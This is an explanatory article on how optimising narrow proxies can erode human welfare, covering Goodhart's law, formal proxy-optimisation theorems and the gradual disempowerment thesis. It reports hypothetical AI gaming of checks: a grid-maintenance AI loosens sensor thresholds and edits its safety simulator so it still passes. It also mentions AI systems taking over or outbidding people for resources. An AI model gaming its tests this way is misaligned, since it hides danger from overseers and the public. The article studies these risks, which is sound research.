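# How narrow optimisation can erode broad human interests: incentive-misalignment arguments about AI

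## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Incentive-misalignment arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) concern harm that comes from systems pursuing the goals people set for them. In these arguments, companies, governments and AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profit, clicks or output per worker, and gradually neglect things that people value but nobody measures. The arguments do not depend on the better-known worry that an AI will deceive its makers and seize control. Institutions had this problem long before computers, and much of the vocabulary comes from economics and the study of public policy.

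### A school and its test scores

Suppose an education authority wants children to get a good education. Education is hard to observe, so the authority tests pupils in reading and mathematics and rewards or punishes schools based on the results. Schools then have a reason to teach those subjects better, but also to cut the time for art, music and social studies, concentrate on pupils close to the pass mark, drill the material most likely to come up, and move weak pupils into programmes exempt from the test. According to Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor who studies educational testing, thinks American schools organised themselves in almost every way around raising scores, often at their pupils' expense.

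The test score is the school's *objective*, meaning whatever its funders, owners or designers train, pay or tell it to increase. The score is also a *proxy*, a simpler, measurable stand-in for what people care about. Music, curiosity and the progress of a pupil who will never reach the pass mark are *omitted features*, things people value that the proxy does not measure. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists other proxies: step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research. People use these proxies because each has some connection with what matters. Neth grants that a proxy can help people decide when the full value is too complicated to measure.

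How much damage a proxy does depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how capably a system searches for ways to raise its objective. A school that checks its test scores once a year will mostly go on teaching, but one that faces closure over them will look for every way to raise them, including ways that bypass learning. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a version of the point about monetary policy in 1975. In Soviet industry, the value, weight and number of goods a factory produced were all useful summaries of its productivity until planners made them official targets. Factories with a weight target then made their heaviest products, so a nail factory made its largest nails, while a nail factory with a target for the number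 of items made its smallest.

Sometimes people go further and tamper with the measurement itself. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and the contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. They taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they said the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test.

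The contractors had a point under the terms of the contract, and the dispute shows why economists distinguish a *principal*, the party on whose behalf someone acts, from an *agent*, the party that acts. The contractors were agents. Their principal was the school authority and, behind it, the families, who wanted educated children but had only a number written into the contract. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. The principal is the user, designer or company, and the agent is the AI system. The two may conflict wherever the goal the principal can specify falls short of the goal the principal has in mind.

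An *aligned AI system* is one that does what its developer or user intends. Such a system can still fail to serve society, because what they intend may harm other people. Economists call an effect on people outside a decision, whether good or bad, an *externality*. For example, if a primary school drops science to raise its reading scores, the secondary school that takes its pupils has to teach what they missed, but the primary school's rating doesn't reflect that extra work.

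*Capture* is the process by which an institution comes to serve a narrow interest instead of the public it exists for. Suppose the firms that sell tests and revision books gained enough sway over the education authority to keep the tests going after parents and teachers had turned against them. That would be capture, and theories of it mostly concern regulators that end up working for the industries they regulate. Goodhart's law needs no such interest group. The authority may be perfectly sincere and its measure may still go bad. (The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the similar phrase "value capture" for something else again, the replacement of a person's or group's rich values by a simplified metric.)

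*Correction* means noticing that an objective is doing harm and changing, limiting or stopping its pursuit. In Texarkana it took an outside evaluator to uncover the trick. In a later American trial of the same kind of contract, the Seattle teachers' union kept watch. Correction required someone who could see the problem and someone in a position to act on it.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand the argument is short. "System" covers a company or a government agency as well as a piece of software.

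1. Powerful systems pursue objectives narrower than human welfare.
2. The more strongly a system optimises such an objective, the more it takes resources away from what the objective omits.
3. The means of correction weaken as the system gains influence, or as it stops needing people.
4. So human welfare erodes, perhaps past the point of recovery.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Neth describes a dilemma about utility functions, which score states of the world by how good they are. A broad utility function takes in many features and might capture what people value, but typically nobody can write it down. A narrow one takes in a few features, such as money, and leaves out most of the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of software that ranks videos, articles and posts. It often maximises engagement, which companies can compute from users' behaviour, but people also care about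 truthfulness, social cohesion and whether their time was well spent.

Premise 2 depends on scarcity. A school day has a fixed number of hours, and a school that gets credit only for reading and arithmetic can gain by taking an hour from anything else. At first there may be no conflict, since pupils who read better also do better in history. The premise applies once the easy gains run out and each further point means giving up more of something else. Neth argues that AI makes this more pressing because developers often train AI systems with a lot of optimisation pressure, and because a system used worldwide can do far more harm with a bad proxy than one person can.

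Still, premise 2 describes a tendency, and actual cases can be mixed. After a court convicted eleven Atlanta educators over a conspiracy to alter pupils' scores on state tests, Education Next's *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains* pointed out that the city had also made remarkable progress on low-stakes measures, which give schools little reason to cheat. So the pressure corrupted the official scores, and pupils in the same city seem to have learned more anyway. (The low-stakes measures were tests too, which leaves the fate of the music lessons open.)

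Premise 3 can come true in two ways. First, an institution can influence the people who are supposed to correct it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its economic power to sway government policy and public attitudes. Second, an institution can stop depending on people. A school needs families to enrol and teachers to turn up, so it cannot neglect either group entirely, whatever its rating formula rewards. This tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes, consent or attention is called *implicit alignment*, and it works without anyone voting or organising a boycott. If AI did the teaching and the money came from somewhere other than taxpayers, a school could disregard many people and keep running. The paper warns that the same change could happen on a much larger scale, which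 it calls *gradual disempowerment*: the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in them.

Step 4 is the conclusion, and it needs all three premises. Without premise 3, the harm may be real but temporary, because people notice it and change the target. Without premises 1 and 2, there would be no particular reason to expect an institution beyond anyone's control to drift in a harmful direction. The conclusion also requires something premise 2 doesn't establish, that people lose more in the omitted features than they gain in the features that count. A town might gladly trade some music lessons for a generation of children who can all read. Neth's answer is that some omitted features matter so much that driving them to their minimum would leave people worse off than when they started, however far the proxy rose. This is easy to believe of health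 or liberty but much less obvious for music lessons. For the harm to be "past the point of recovery", correction would also have to fail permanently, not just come late.

The argument has two versions, which rest on different premises. The version about incomplete objectives, developed by Neth and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, rests on premises 1 and 2. Its central idea is that combining a narrow target with a capable optimiser is enough to cause harm, whoever is in charge. The version about institutions, developed by Kulveit and colleagues, rests on premise 3. They think economies and states serve people fairly well at present, largely because these institutions depend on people, and that AI could remove this dependence. They also draw on premise 2, because they expect AI to pursue rewards more effectively wherever institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people.

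Neither version needs an AI system that schemes or seeks power. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system only raises the quantity its designer chose. In *What failure looks like* and the discussion beneath it, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) likewise separates a story in which "our only problem is specifying goals" from one about AI systems that seek influence. Kulveit and colleagues trace the drift to ordinary motives. Companies that build AI resist some regulation to protect future profits, and states compete over AI research for economic and strategic advantage. Every AI system could follow its instructions while society moved away from what people want. Scheming would presumably make this worse, but a safety test for deception alone could pass every system in the stories that don't involve scheming.

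### Lower welfare, lost influence and concentrated power

Discussions of these risks often treat three separate outcomes as one: people live worse lives, people lose influence over what happens, and a few people gain power over everyone else. Any of them can occur without the others.

Lower welfare means worse health, less security, or less of anything else that makes a life go well. It can happen even when people in a society keep all their power. For example, if voters adopt a bad school test and keep re-electing the board that runs it, they harm their own children, but they could end the test next year.

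People lose influence when they can no longer steer the economy, the state or the culture they live in. Kulveit and colleagues call a milder form of this "relative disempowerment". Wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy and AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions, but people live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income. They may stay rich, and their quality of life need not fall below today's level. Kulveit and colleagues still count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. Someone who cares only about how well people live might disagree, but would have to explain what protects a comfortable population that cannot defend its comforts. In the harsher form, "absolute disempowerment", people lose welfare as well as influence. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and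 they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Concentrated power is different because some humans remain in charge. The owners of a few AI companies, or the rulers of a state with an automated army, might control what many people used to share, and they might treat everyone else well or badly. Most people would lose about as much influence as if machines had taken over, but humans would still be in control. Kulveit and colleagues observe that existing debate often focuses on this danger, and they add that people must also consider the possibility that a great deal of power passes from humans to AI systems.

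The distinction affects both what counts as evidence and which remedies would work. Rising household incomes are evidence against a fall in welfare, but they don't show whether people are keeping their influence. A law that kept every AI company under human control would guard against one way of losing power to machines, but it would not stop a few shareholders from gaining that power themselves.

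Some people hold that pursuing a narrow objective harms what it leaves out, and others that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. Some sceptics expect markets and revised objectives to limit the damage, while others expect aligned AI and human ownership to keep people in charge. The four groups disagree about whether pursuing a measured goal harms people in practice, whether correction comes in time, how far institutions have ever served people out of need for them, and whether AI systems that obey their owners would be enough to protect everyone else.

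## The case that a narrow objective harms what it leaves out

### Getting what you measure

The first half of Christiano's essay describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI systems never need to attack anyone. It starts with a campaign that wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for whatever would win his vote. Neither method is much use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. No quick signal shows whether that help succeeded, so the helper has to understand the question and have reasons to think the advice will turn out well.

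Christiano argues that, in many areas, a measurable goal is easier to pursue by trial and error than the goal it stands for. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, for example, and raising people's reported life satisfaction is easier than helping them live good lives. Institutions already lean towards the measurable goals. Machine learning, which improves software by trial and error on data, should widen the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever score best. People now steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want, but Christiano expects this kind of reasoning to weaken relative to the kind that trial and error produces.

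At first the proxies track what people want, but eventually they don't. Companies deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, until the best remaining ways to raise profit are to manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal. Police forces reduce complaints, at first by doing their job and eventually by hiding failures and coercing the people who complain. Investors who try to use their profits to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

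People would notice some of this and respond by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. Christiano thinks this would work for a time. But as the economy became more complex, fixing proxies would become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people would hand the job to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something measurable. Reformers would eventually face "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a while.

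In the discussion beneath the essay, Christiano adds that his median expectation is that people will solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. He also concedes that the slow phase could look brief to an onlooker, perhaps lasting on the order of a year before AI systems took over outright. The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that this phase would be stable. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-maximising manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, he argues, they would go on to lose nearly everything.

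The essay tells a story, so a reader can accept each of its examples without accepting that things must go that way. Its hardest claim to justify is that optimising a proxy harms what the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an argument for why a company that doesn't measure its customers' peace of mind would harm it rather than leave it alone.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

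Their model describes the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value. Four ingredients complete it.

- **Welfare** depends on all the features, and it rises whenever any one of them rises while the others stay the same.
- **A cost function** also rises with every feature. A state of the world is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit, so people cannot have unlimited amounts of everything.
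- **A lower bound** for each feature marks the lowest value it can take.
- **The proxy** counts only some of the features, and it rises with each feature it counts.

A designer gives the proxy to an AI system, which then changes the world step by step. The model requires only that every state along the way be feasible and that the proxy's value eventually approach its maximum across all feasible states.

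Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the process settles at a state *s* in which some omitted feature *k* is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower *k* by a small amount ε. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't count *k*. The cost falls, because cost rises and falls with every feature.
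3. Spend what this frees on a feature *j* that the proxy does count, raising it by a small amount δ. Cost changes smoothly, without jumps, so some δ above zero is small enough to keep the new state feasible.
4. The new state has a higher proxy score than *s*. But *s* was supposed to have the highest score of any feasible state, so the supposition in step 1 was false.

An omitted feature, such as people's peace of mind, uses up resources. Whenever there is more of it than the minimum, the system can raise its score by reducing it and using those resources for what the objective measures. A strong optimiser will therefore do this. The proof doesn't require the system to be hostile to the feature, or even to represent it.

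The theorem alone does not show that these losses outweigh the gains elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state "may not even be suboptimal".

### A worked example: ranking posts for users

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this model to their example of ranking software. The designer cares about four features, and welfare is their sum: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the four squared values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality can be measured at some expense, so the designer includes these two in the proxy and leaves out diversity and well-being. Let the lower bound of each feature be zero.

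The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with the features in the order given above. Its squares sum to 100, and its welfare is 20. Suppose the platform begins at (3, 3, 6, 6), where welfare is 18, as it might with a plain chronological feed that is good for the community but earns little. The table shows a system that raises the two counted features together and wastes nothing.

| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Proxy score | Welfare |
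|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6.7, 6.7, 2.3, 2.3) | 13.4 | 18 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and welfare rise together, so a designer who checked the results halfway through would have good reason to continue. Then welfare starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising.

The turn happens because the rate of exchange between features changes. The resources a feature uses depend on its square, so raising it a little takes more when it is already high. At the start, giving up a small amount of well-being (at 6) frees enough resources to add about twice as much revenue (at 3), which is a good trade. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one. At (7, 7, 1, 1), taking well-being from 1 to 0 frees only one of the 100 units, which raises revenue from 7 to just 7.07. The system makes this trade anyway, because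 its score includes the platform's gain of 0.07 but not the community's loss of a full point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this rate *sensitivity*, the change in welfare per unit of cost spent on a feature. In their example, the same pattern appears whichever two features the proxy includes, so the designer couldn't have avoided the problem by picking a different pair.

However, welfare doesn't have to rise and fall smoothly. The general model determines only where welfare ends up, so a system could also sacrifice well-being on the first day for a tiny gain in revenue, causing welfare to fall immediately.

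The result looks different if the platform starts out badly run. Suppose it begins at (2, 2, 2, 2), poor in everything, with a welfare of 8. The same system with the same proxy still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Diversity and well-being again fall to zero, as Theorem 1 requires, but welfare rises to 14.1, so the platform would look like a success compared with its own past.

### When optimising a proxy makes people worse off

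Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. It requires that, for any chosen level of welfare, the states that are worth at least that much and stay within the cost limit form a *compact* set, setting aside the lower bounds for now. A set of lists of numbers is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch away to infinity. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than the chosen level.

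Theorem 2 states that this condition holds if and only if incomplete proxies are harmful in the following sense. For any proxy that leaves something out, any feature it omits, and any level of welfare, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring welfare down to that level or below if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

One direction of the proof resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least the chosen level has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the system can still raise a counted feature by lowering an omitted one, provided the omitted feature has room to fall. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least the chosen level, so its welfare must be below that level. A system that maximises the proxy therefore ends up below the chosen level of welfare.

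The ranking example shows the effect of a lower bound on well-being. A feature's square rises with the feature only above zero, so values below zero need another rule. Suppose that each point of well-being below zero frees one unit of the budget, because a platform can always make a little more money by making its users worse off. If well-being can fall to −44, the system has 144 units to spend on revenue and engagement. The proxy rises from 14.1 to 17, and welfare falls from 14.1 to −27. If well-being can fall to −300, the proxy reaches 28 and welfare is about −272.

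Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong condition, in one way too weak and in another too strong.

The two starting points show the weakness. Both platforms have the same welfare function and the same cost function, so compactness holds for both or for neither. But with lower bounds at zero, one platform ends with lower welfare than it started with and the other with higher. Theorem 2 describes what happens if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. At (2, 2, 2, 2), "the lower bound rescues us," as Neth writes of a similar case.

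Compactness is too strong because it excludes every welfare function that has a worst possible level. Welfare in the example can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The platform that started at (3, 3, 6, 6) still ends in a worse state than it began. But every feasible state is now worth at least 0, even those with features arbitrarily far below zero, so the set of states worth at least 0 is unbounded and compactness fails. Neth finds it implausible that proxies could do harm only if welfare can fall without limit.

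Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. The first, *Minimal Balance*, is that in every feasible state with the highest possible welfare, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. This holds in the example, because diversity and well-being are both at 5 in the best state. By Theorem 1, optimising the proxy drives both to zero, so it cannot lead to the best state. Minimal Balance is a weak condition, because people need only agree on what the best state looks like, not on how to rank the others.

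Hardly anyone expects to reach the best state, so missing it is a mild complaint. The second condition, *Actual Balance*, compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today's.

At (3, 3, 6, 6), well-being passes this test. If well-being is zero, the other three features can add up to at most 17.3, using the whole budget with each at about 5.8. Today's welfare is 18, so any state without well-being is worse than the present. Since optimising the proxy ends in such a state, it must eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. At (2, 2, 2, 2), both omitted features fail the test, because a platform with no well-being could still be worth more than twice as much as the present one.

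Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best feasible state and the state the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between today's state and the state the proxy leads to. In the example, the ideal loss is 5.9 from either start. This is also the most it would be worth giving up to measure welfare fully and pursue it directly. The actual loss is 3.9 from the first start and −6.1, a gain, from the second.

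This makes the argument more persuasive but also more conditional. Compactness concerned the shape of a function that nobody can write down, whereas people can judge roughly from ordinary experience whether Actual Balance holds. It very likely holds in a comfortable society with decent institutions. But a society in severe poverty might reasonably give up much that nobody measures in return for food and medicine. The theorem doesn't determine which of these a real society resembles, and people who disagree about narrow objectives may often be disagreeing about this.

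These results all concern the long run. Theorem 1 describes the state at which optimisation settles, and Neth stresses that it implies nothing about how quickly a system gets there, which would require further assumptions about the route. In the table above, welfare falls back to its starting value of 18 when the proxy has reached 13.4 out of a possible 14.1, so almost all of the proxy's rise happens before anyone is worse off than at the start. How soon that point arrives, if ever, depends on the actual system, though Neth adds that it would be foolish to hope we will all be dead before then.

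### Proxies that leave nothing out

The designer of the ranking system could respond by adding diversity and well-being to the proxy, and Theorem 1 would then no longer apply. Neth points out that omitting features is only one way a proxy can be flawed, and that a proxy might instead count every feature but weigh them wrongly.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an AI system, test whether its values are close enough to human values, and deploy it if it passes. They ask whether a system with catastrophic values could pass the test. "Catastrophic" here means that, as the system's power to optimise grows without limit, human welfare approaches the lowest level that any available state offers.

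The simplest illustration is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. An AI system can let each train go straight or make it turn. People want both trains to go straight, because turning causes delay and the trains crash if both turn.

| State of the junction | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
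| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees exactly with people about three of the four states. It would pass a test that allowed disagreement on a quarter of the states, and if it were sufficiently capable, it would then bring about the crash. The error matters so much because the state the designers got wrong has the highest score, so a strong system heads for it. A weak system that mostly chose among the first three states would behave well.

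Cross and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If there are finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass any test that tolerates an error about even one state. Twenty switches have more than a million possible states, so a test would have to catch an error rate of about one in a million. If people regard some states as perfect, the test can be somewhat looser, because a catastrophic system must then be wrong about all of the perfect states as well as a bad one. If the states vary continuously, no tolerance above zero is strict enough, because someone can always add a spike to the human value function at the worst state that is so thin that random testing almost never lands on it.

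Cross and colleagues also return to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting, with a proxy that counts every feature. Optimising such a proxy always leads to a state in which nobody could have more of one feature without having less of another. Some of these states may still be terrible, and however bad such a state is, some proxy that counts every feature will lead to it. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant, with a proxy that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the system serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

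Adding a feature to the proxy protects people only if its weight is roughly right. Suppose the proxy in the ranking example counts all four features but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. With all lower bounds at zero, the system settles at about (9.9, 1, 1, 1), which is worth 12.8, less than the 14.1 that came from leaving two features out.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. A value function that matches human values everywhere except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state would be strange, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce. The railway table should therefore worry someone who relies on testing alone, but it is weak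 evidence that a given system is dangerous.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe for a very capable system to pursue. They consider objectives that reward outcomes, however the system brings them about. Developers want such objectives because they could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

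They define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the value of acting with no information about the world or about what people want, which represents how things are before anyone deploys the AI. For example, an untrained robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The second is the value that results when an extremely capable system pursues an arbitrary objective unrelated to what people want. They expect this value to be much lower, since such a system would rearrange the world to suit a meaningless target. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the two.

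Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information the objective must contain if the system is to stay above the threshold:

information needed ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. *D* is a measure from information theory that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and it roughly tracks the number of bits needed to pick out one of them. Multiplying is necessary because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank many safe outcomes as backups. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs about a million of them.

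Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An outcome is the whole future stream of requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one could take terabytes. No designer could supply terabytes for each of millions or billions of backups. In their example of how such a system might go wrong, its objective rewards fewer outages and passing a simulated safety test. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the system loosens the sensors' thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a huge blackout grows. A designer could patch either trick after spotting it, but there are far too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

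The bound is more alarming the rarer safe outcomes are. If one arbitrary outcome in a thousand were safe, specifying one would take about ten bits, and doing so for a million backups would take little more than a megabyte. The terabyte figure comes from assuming that safe futures are an extremely small share of all possible data streams. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of any other. People's values don't fit that assumption, since anyone who knows that a blackout in one town is bad can infer that a blackout in the next town is bad too.

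Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and the system can generalise perfectly within a group. They argue that the number of backups would stay as large, but this depends on a whole group being no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody tampers with the safety equipment", which a system could bring about in countless ways. They show convincingly that some problems would need impossibly detailed objectives, but leave open whether running a grid is one of them.

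### How much optimisation is too much

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They consider a system that must stay close to the harmless, uninformed way of acting, and they vary how far it may depart from it. However few bits the designer can supply, they can specify some objective that, with some small amount of optimisation pressure, leads to a better outcome than having no AI at all. This result assumes that some uninformed ways of acting can turn out better than others. A crude objective can therefore be valuable when a limited system pursues it, even if it would be catastrophic with unlimited optimisation.

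The ranking example has the same shape. A system that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have helped its designer greatly, even though its proxy left out half of what mattered. Neth notes that researchers have seen similar curves in experiments that train AI on a simplified reward. But neither the proxy score nor the system's own records show where the peak is. Finding it requires some independent way to judge whether things are getting better, and so does changing the proxy or stopping in time.

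Whether there is a peak at all depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reports mathematical results on this by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi. The proxy score is the true value plus an error. Optimising harder narrows the selection to the options with the highest scores, and an option can score that highly through high true value or a large error. Which kind dominates depends on the *tails* of the true values and the errors, meaning how often extreme values occur.

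Someone choosing the best of a million videos by their ratings will find an excellent one if the videos differ enormously in quality and the ratings are off by only a little. In that case, searching through more videos helps. But if quality varies modestly and a few ratings are wildly inflated, the top of the list will consist of the videos with the most inflated ratings, and searching ten times as many videos would mostly turn up larger rating errors.

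In these results, further optimisation remains useful when true value has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of true value, the link between score and true value among the selected options weakens towards zero, and optimisation becomes useless. When the error's tail is heavier still, the link turns negative and more optimisation does harm, in some cases without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions, so the rule about tails is well supported but not yet a general law.

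Maier and colleagues conclude that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated, an error can grow along any dimension that the proxy doesn't constrain, and nobody can measure the tail of the error without being able to write down the true value. They therefore want a firm limit on how far developers optimise such systems. But the step from an unmeasurable tail to harm as a plausible default is a judgement, because not knowing how heavy the tail is gives a reason for caution without showing that it is heavy.

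### Where real AI systems may differ from the models

The theorems follow from their assumptions, but actual AI systems may not satisfy several of those assumptions.

The first assumption is that the objective never changes. Companies often revise their systems' objectives, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can help under certain conditions. Marklund and colleagues limit their result to an objective that the designer specifies once, before the system learns about its surroundings.

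Theorem 1 also assumes complete optimisation, meaning that the system pushes the proxy as high as possible. Maier and colleagues explain why trained models fall short of this. A finite model cannot represent every possible behaviour, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best available settings. An image classifier, for example, always gets some images wrong, however long its developers train it. A system that optimises incompletely might stop near the top of the welfare curve and never reach the harmful end.

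Maier and colleagues find the same facts less comforting, because a model that doesn't quite pursue its stated objective may pursue something else. This adds a second gap to the one between the objective and what people want. Imperfect training therefore makes a system less extreme in some respects but less predictable in others. Maier and colleagues cite a vision model that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and so failed when an insect appeared against an unusual background.

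Developers also freeze many AI systems after training, so the released versions no longer learn and aren't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to determine when such frozen systems are safe, since some researchers worry that they may still behave as though they were pursuing an outcome. The company that releases the system does continue to optimise, however. If it keeps whichever version earns the most, the company and its software together may fit the model better than the software alone.

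Step 2 of the proof relies on a less obvious assumption, that the system can always lower one feature without losing any of another. On a real platform, miserable users may leave, and then advertising revenue falls along with well-being. When the proxy depends on something people value, optimising the proxy favours preserving that thing, at least up to the point where more of it no longer raises the proxy. The argument is strongest for things that can decline without anyone leaving or paying less, such as the truthfulness of what people read or the interests of people who never use the product.

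Finally, the model assumes that a single optimiser is the only thing affecting the world. Neth observes that outside events or other people's actions could keep omitted features from falling to their minimum. They could also make matters worse, or hide the cause of a decline, so that people blame a harmless proxy for a bad year or overlook the harm a proxy does because the year was good. Neth thinks it would be unwise to count on such influences always helping.

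## The case that institutions stop serving people they no longer need

Of the outside influences that might keep a narrow objective from doing its worst, the most dependable so far has been other people. A company that pursues nothing but profit still has to find workers willing to do the job and customers willing to pay, and both can walk away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a version of their gradual disempowerment paper for a leading machine-learning conference, argue that AI could remove this restraint from the economy, the state and culture. (Their co-authors are Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud.)

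The idea gained some attention in under two years. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling global problems, published a profile that called it potentially very important and noted disagreement about how serious it is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, drew a connection to it. In October 2026, CBS News covered it for a general audience, most of whom had probably not heard of it, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, where one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

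### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims.

1. Economies, states and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people at present. They broadly reward and produce outcomes that people want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems run on human labour and thought.
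3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both sorts, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may make the harm worse.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the rest.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable even to keep themselves alive.

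The argument depends most on claim 2. Implicit alignment is harder to notice than elections or boycotts because no society has ever been without it. Consider a government that wants to drive an unpopular minority from their homes. It needs clerks to draw up the lists, drivers to bring the buses and police to knock on doors. Some will refuse, some will warn the families, and some will do the job badly on purpose. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and it has often failed. But it makes the cruelty harder to carry out, and it would disappear if software drew up the lists and machines did the rest.

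People's deliberate influence also depends on their being useful. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold, and most people get their money from wages, so claim 3 covers voting and shopping as well as work.

### The economy, the state and culture

In the economy, people matter as workers and customers. Firms pay wages because they need the work, and people spend those wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. Employees also use their own judgement, and some refuse to falsify safety records. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, their spending power and the chance to refuse.

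Companies can keep selling even if people without wages can't buy anything, because their customers can be other companies. A mine can sell metal to a chip maker, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells engineering work to the mine. Suppose households now buy 70 of every 100 units an economy produces. If output grows tenfold through trade of this kind and households buy the same amount as before, their share falls to 7 in every 100. By that measure they are no poorer, but a landowner choosing between a block of flats and another data centre now has a much richer bidder for the data centre, so the rent on existing flats will rise.

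A state needs people's money, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. It needs soldiers and police, who come from the population they may have to confront and sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. It also needs officials, who can leak documents or delay carrying out orders. If AI systems earn the income, guard the streets and process the files, the state can do without all of these people.

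Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose force too, even though a vote counts whether or not the voter is useful. As AI systems draft and administer more of the law, the rules could become too complex for voters or elected politicians to understand. Governments that lose elections leave office partly because of law and habit, but also because they know that staying on would bring strikes, unpaid taxes and perhaps a mutiny. A government with automated workers and soldiers would have less reason to fear these.

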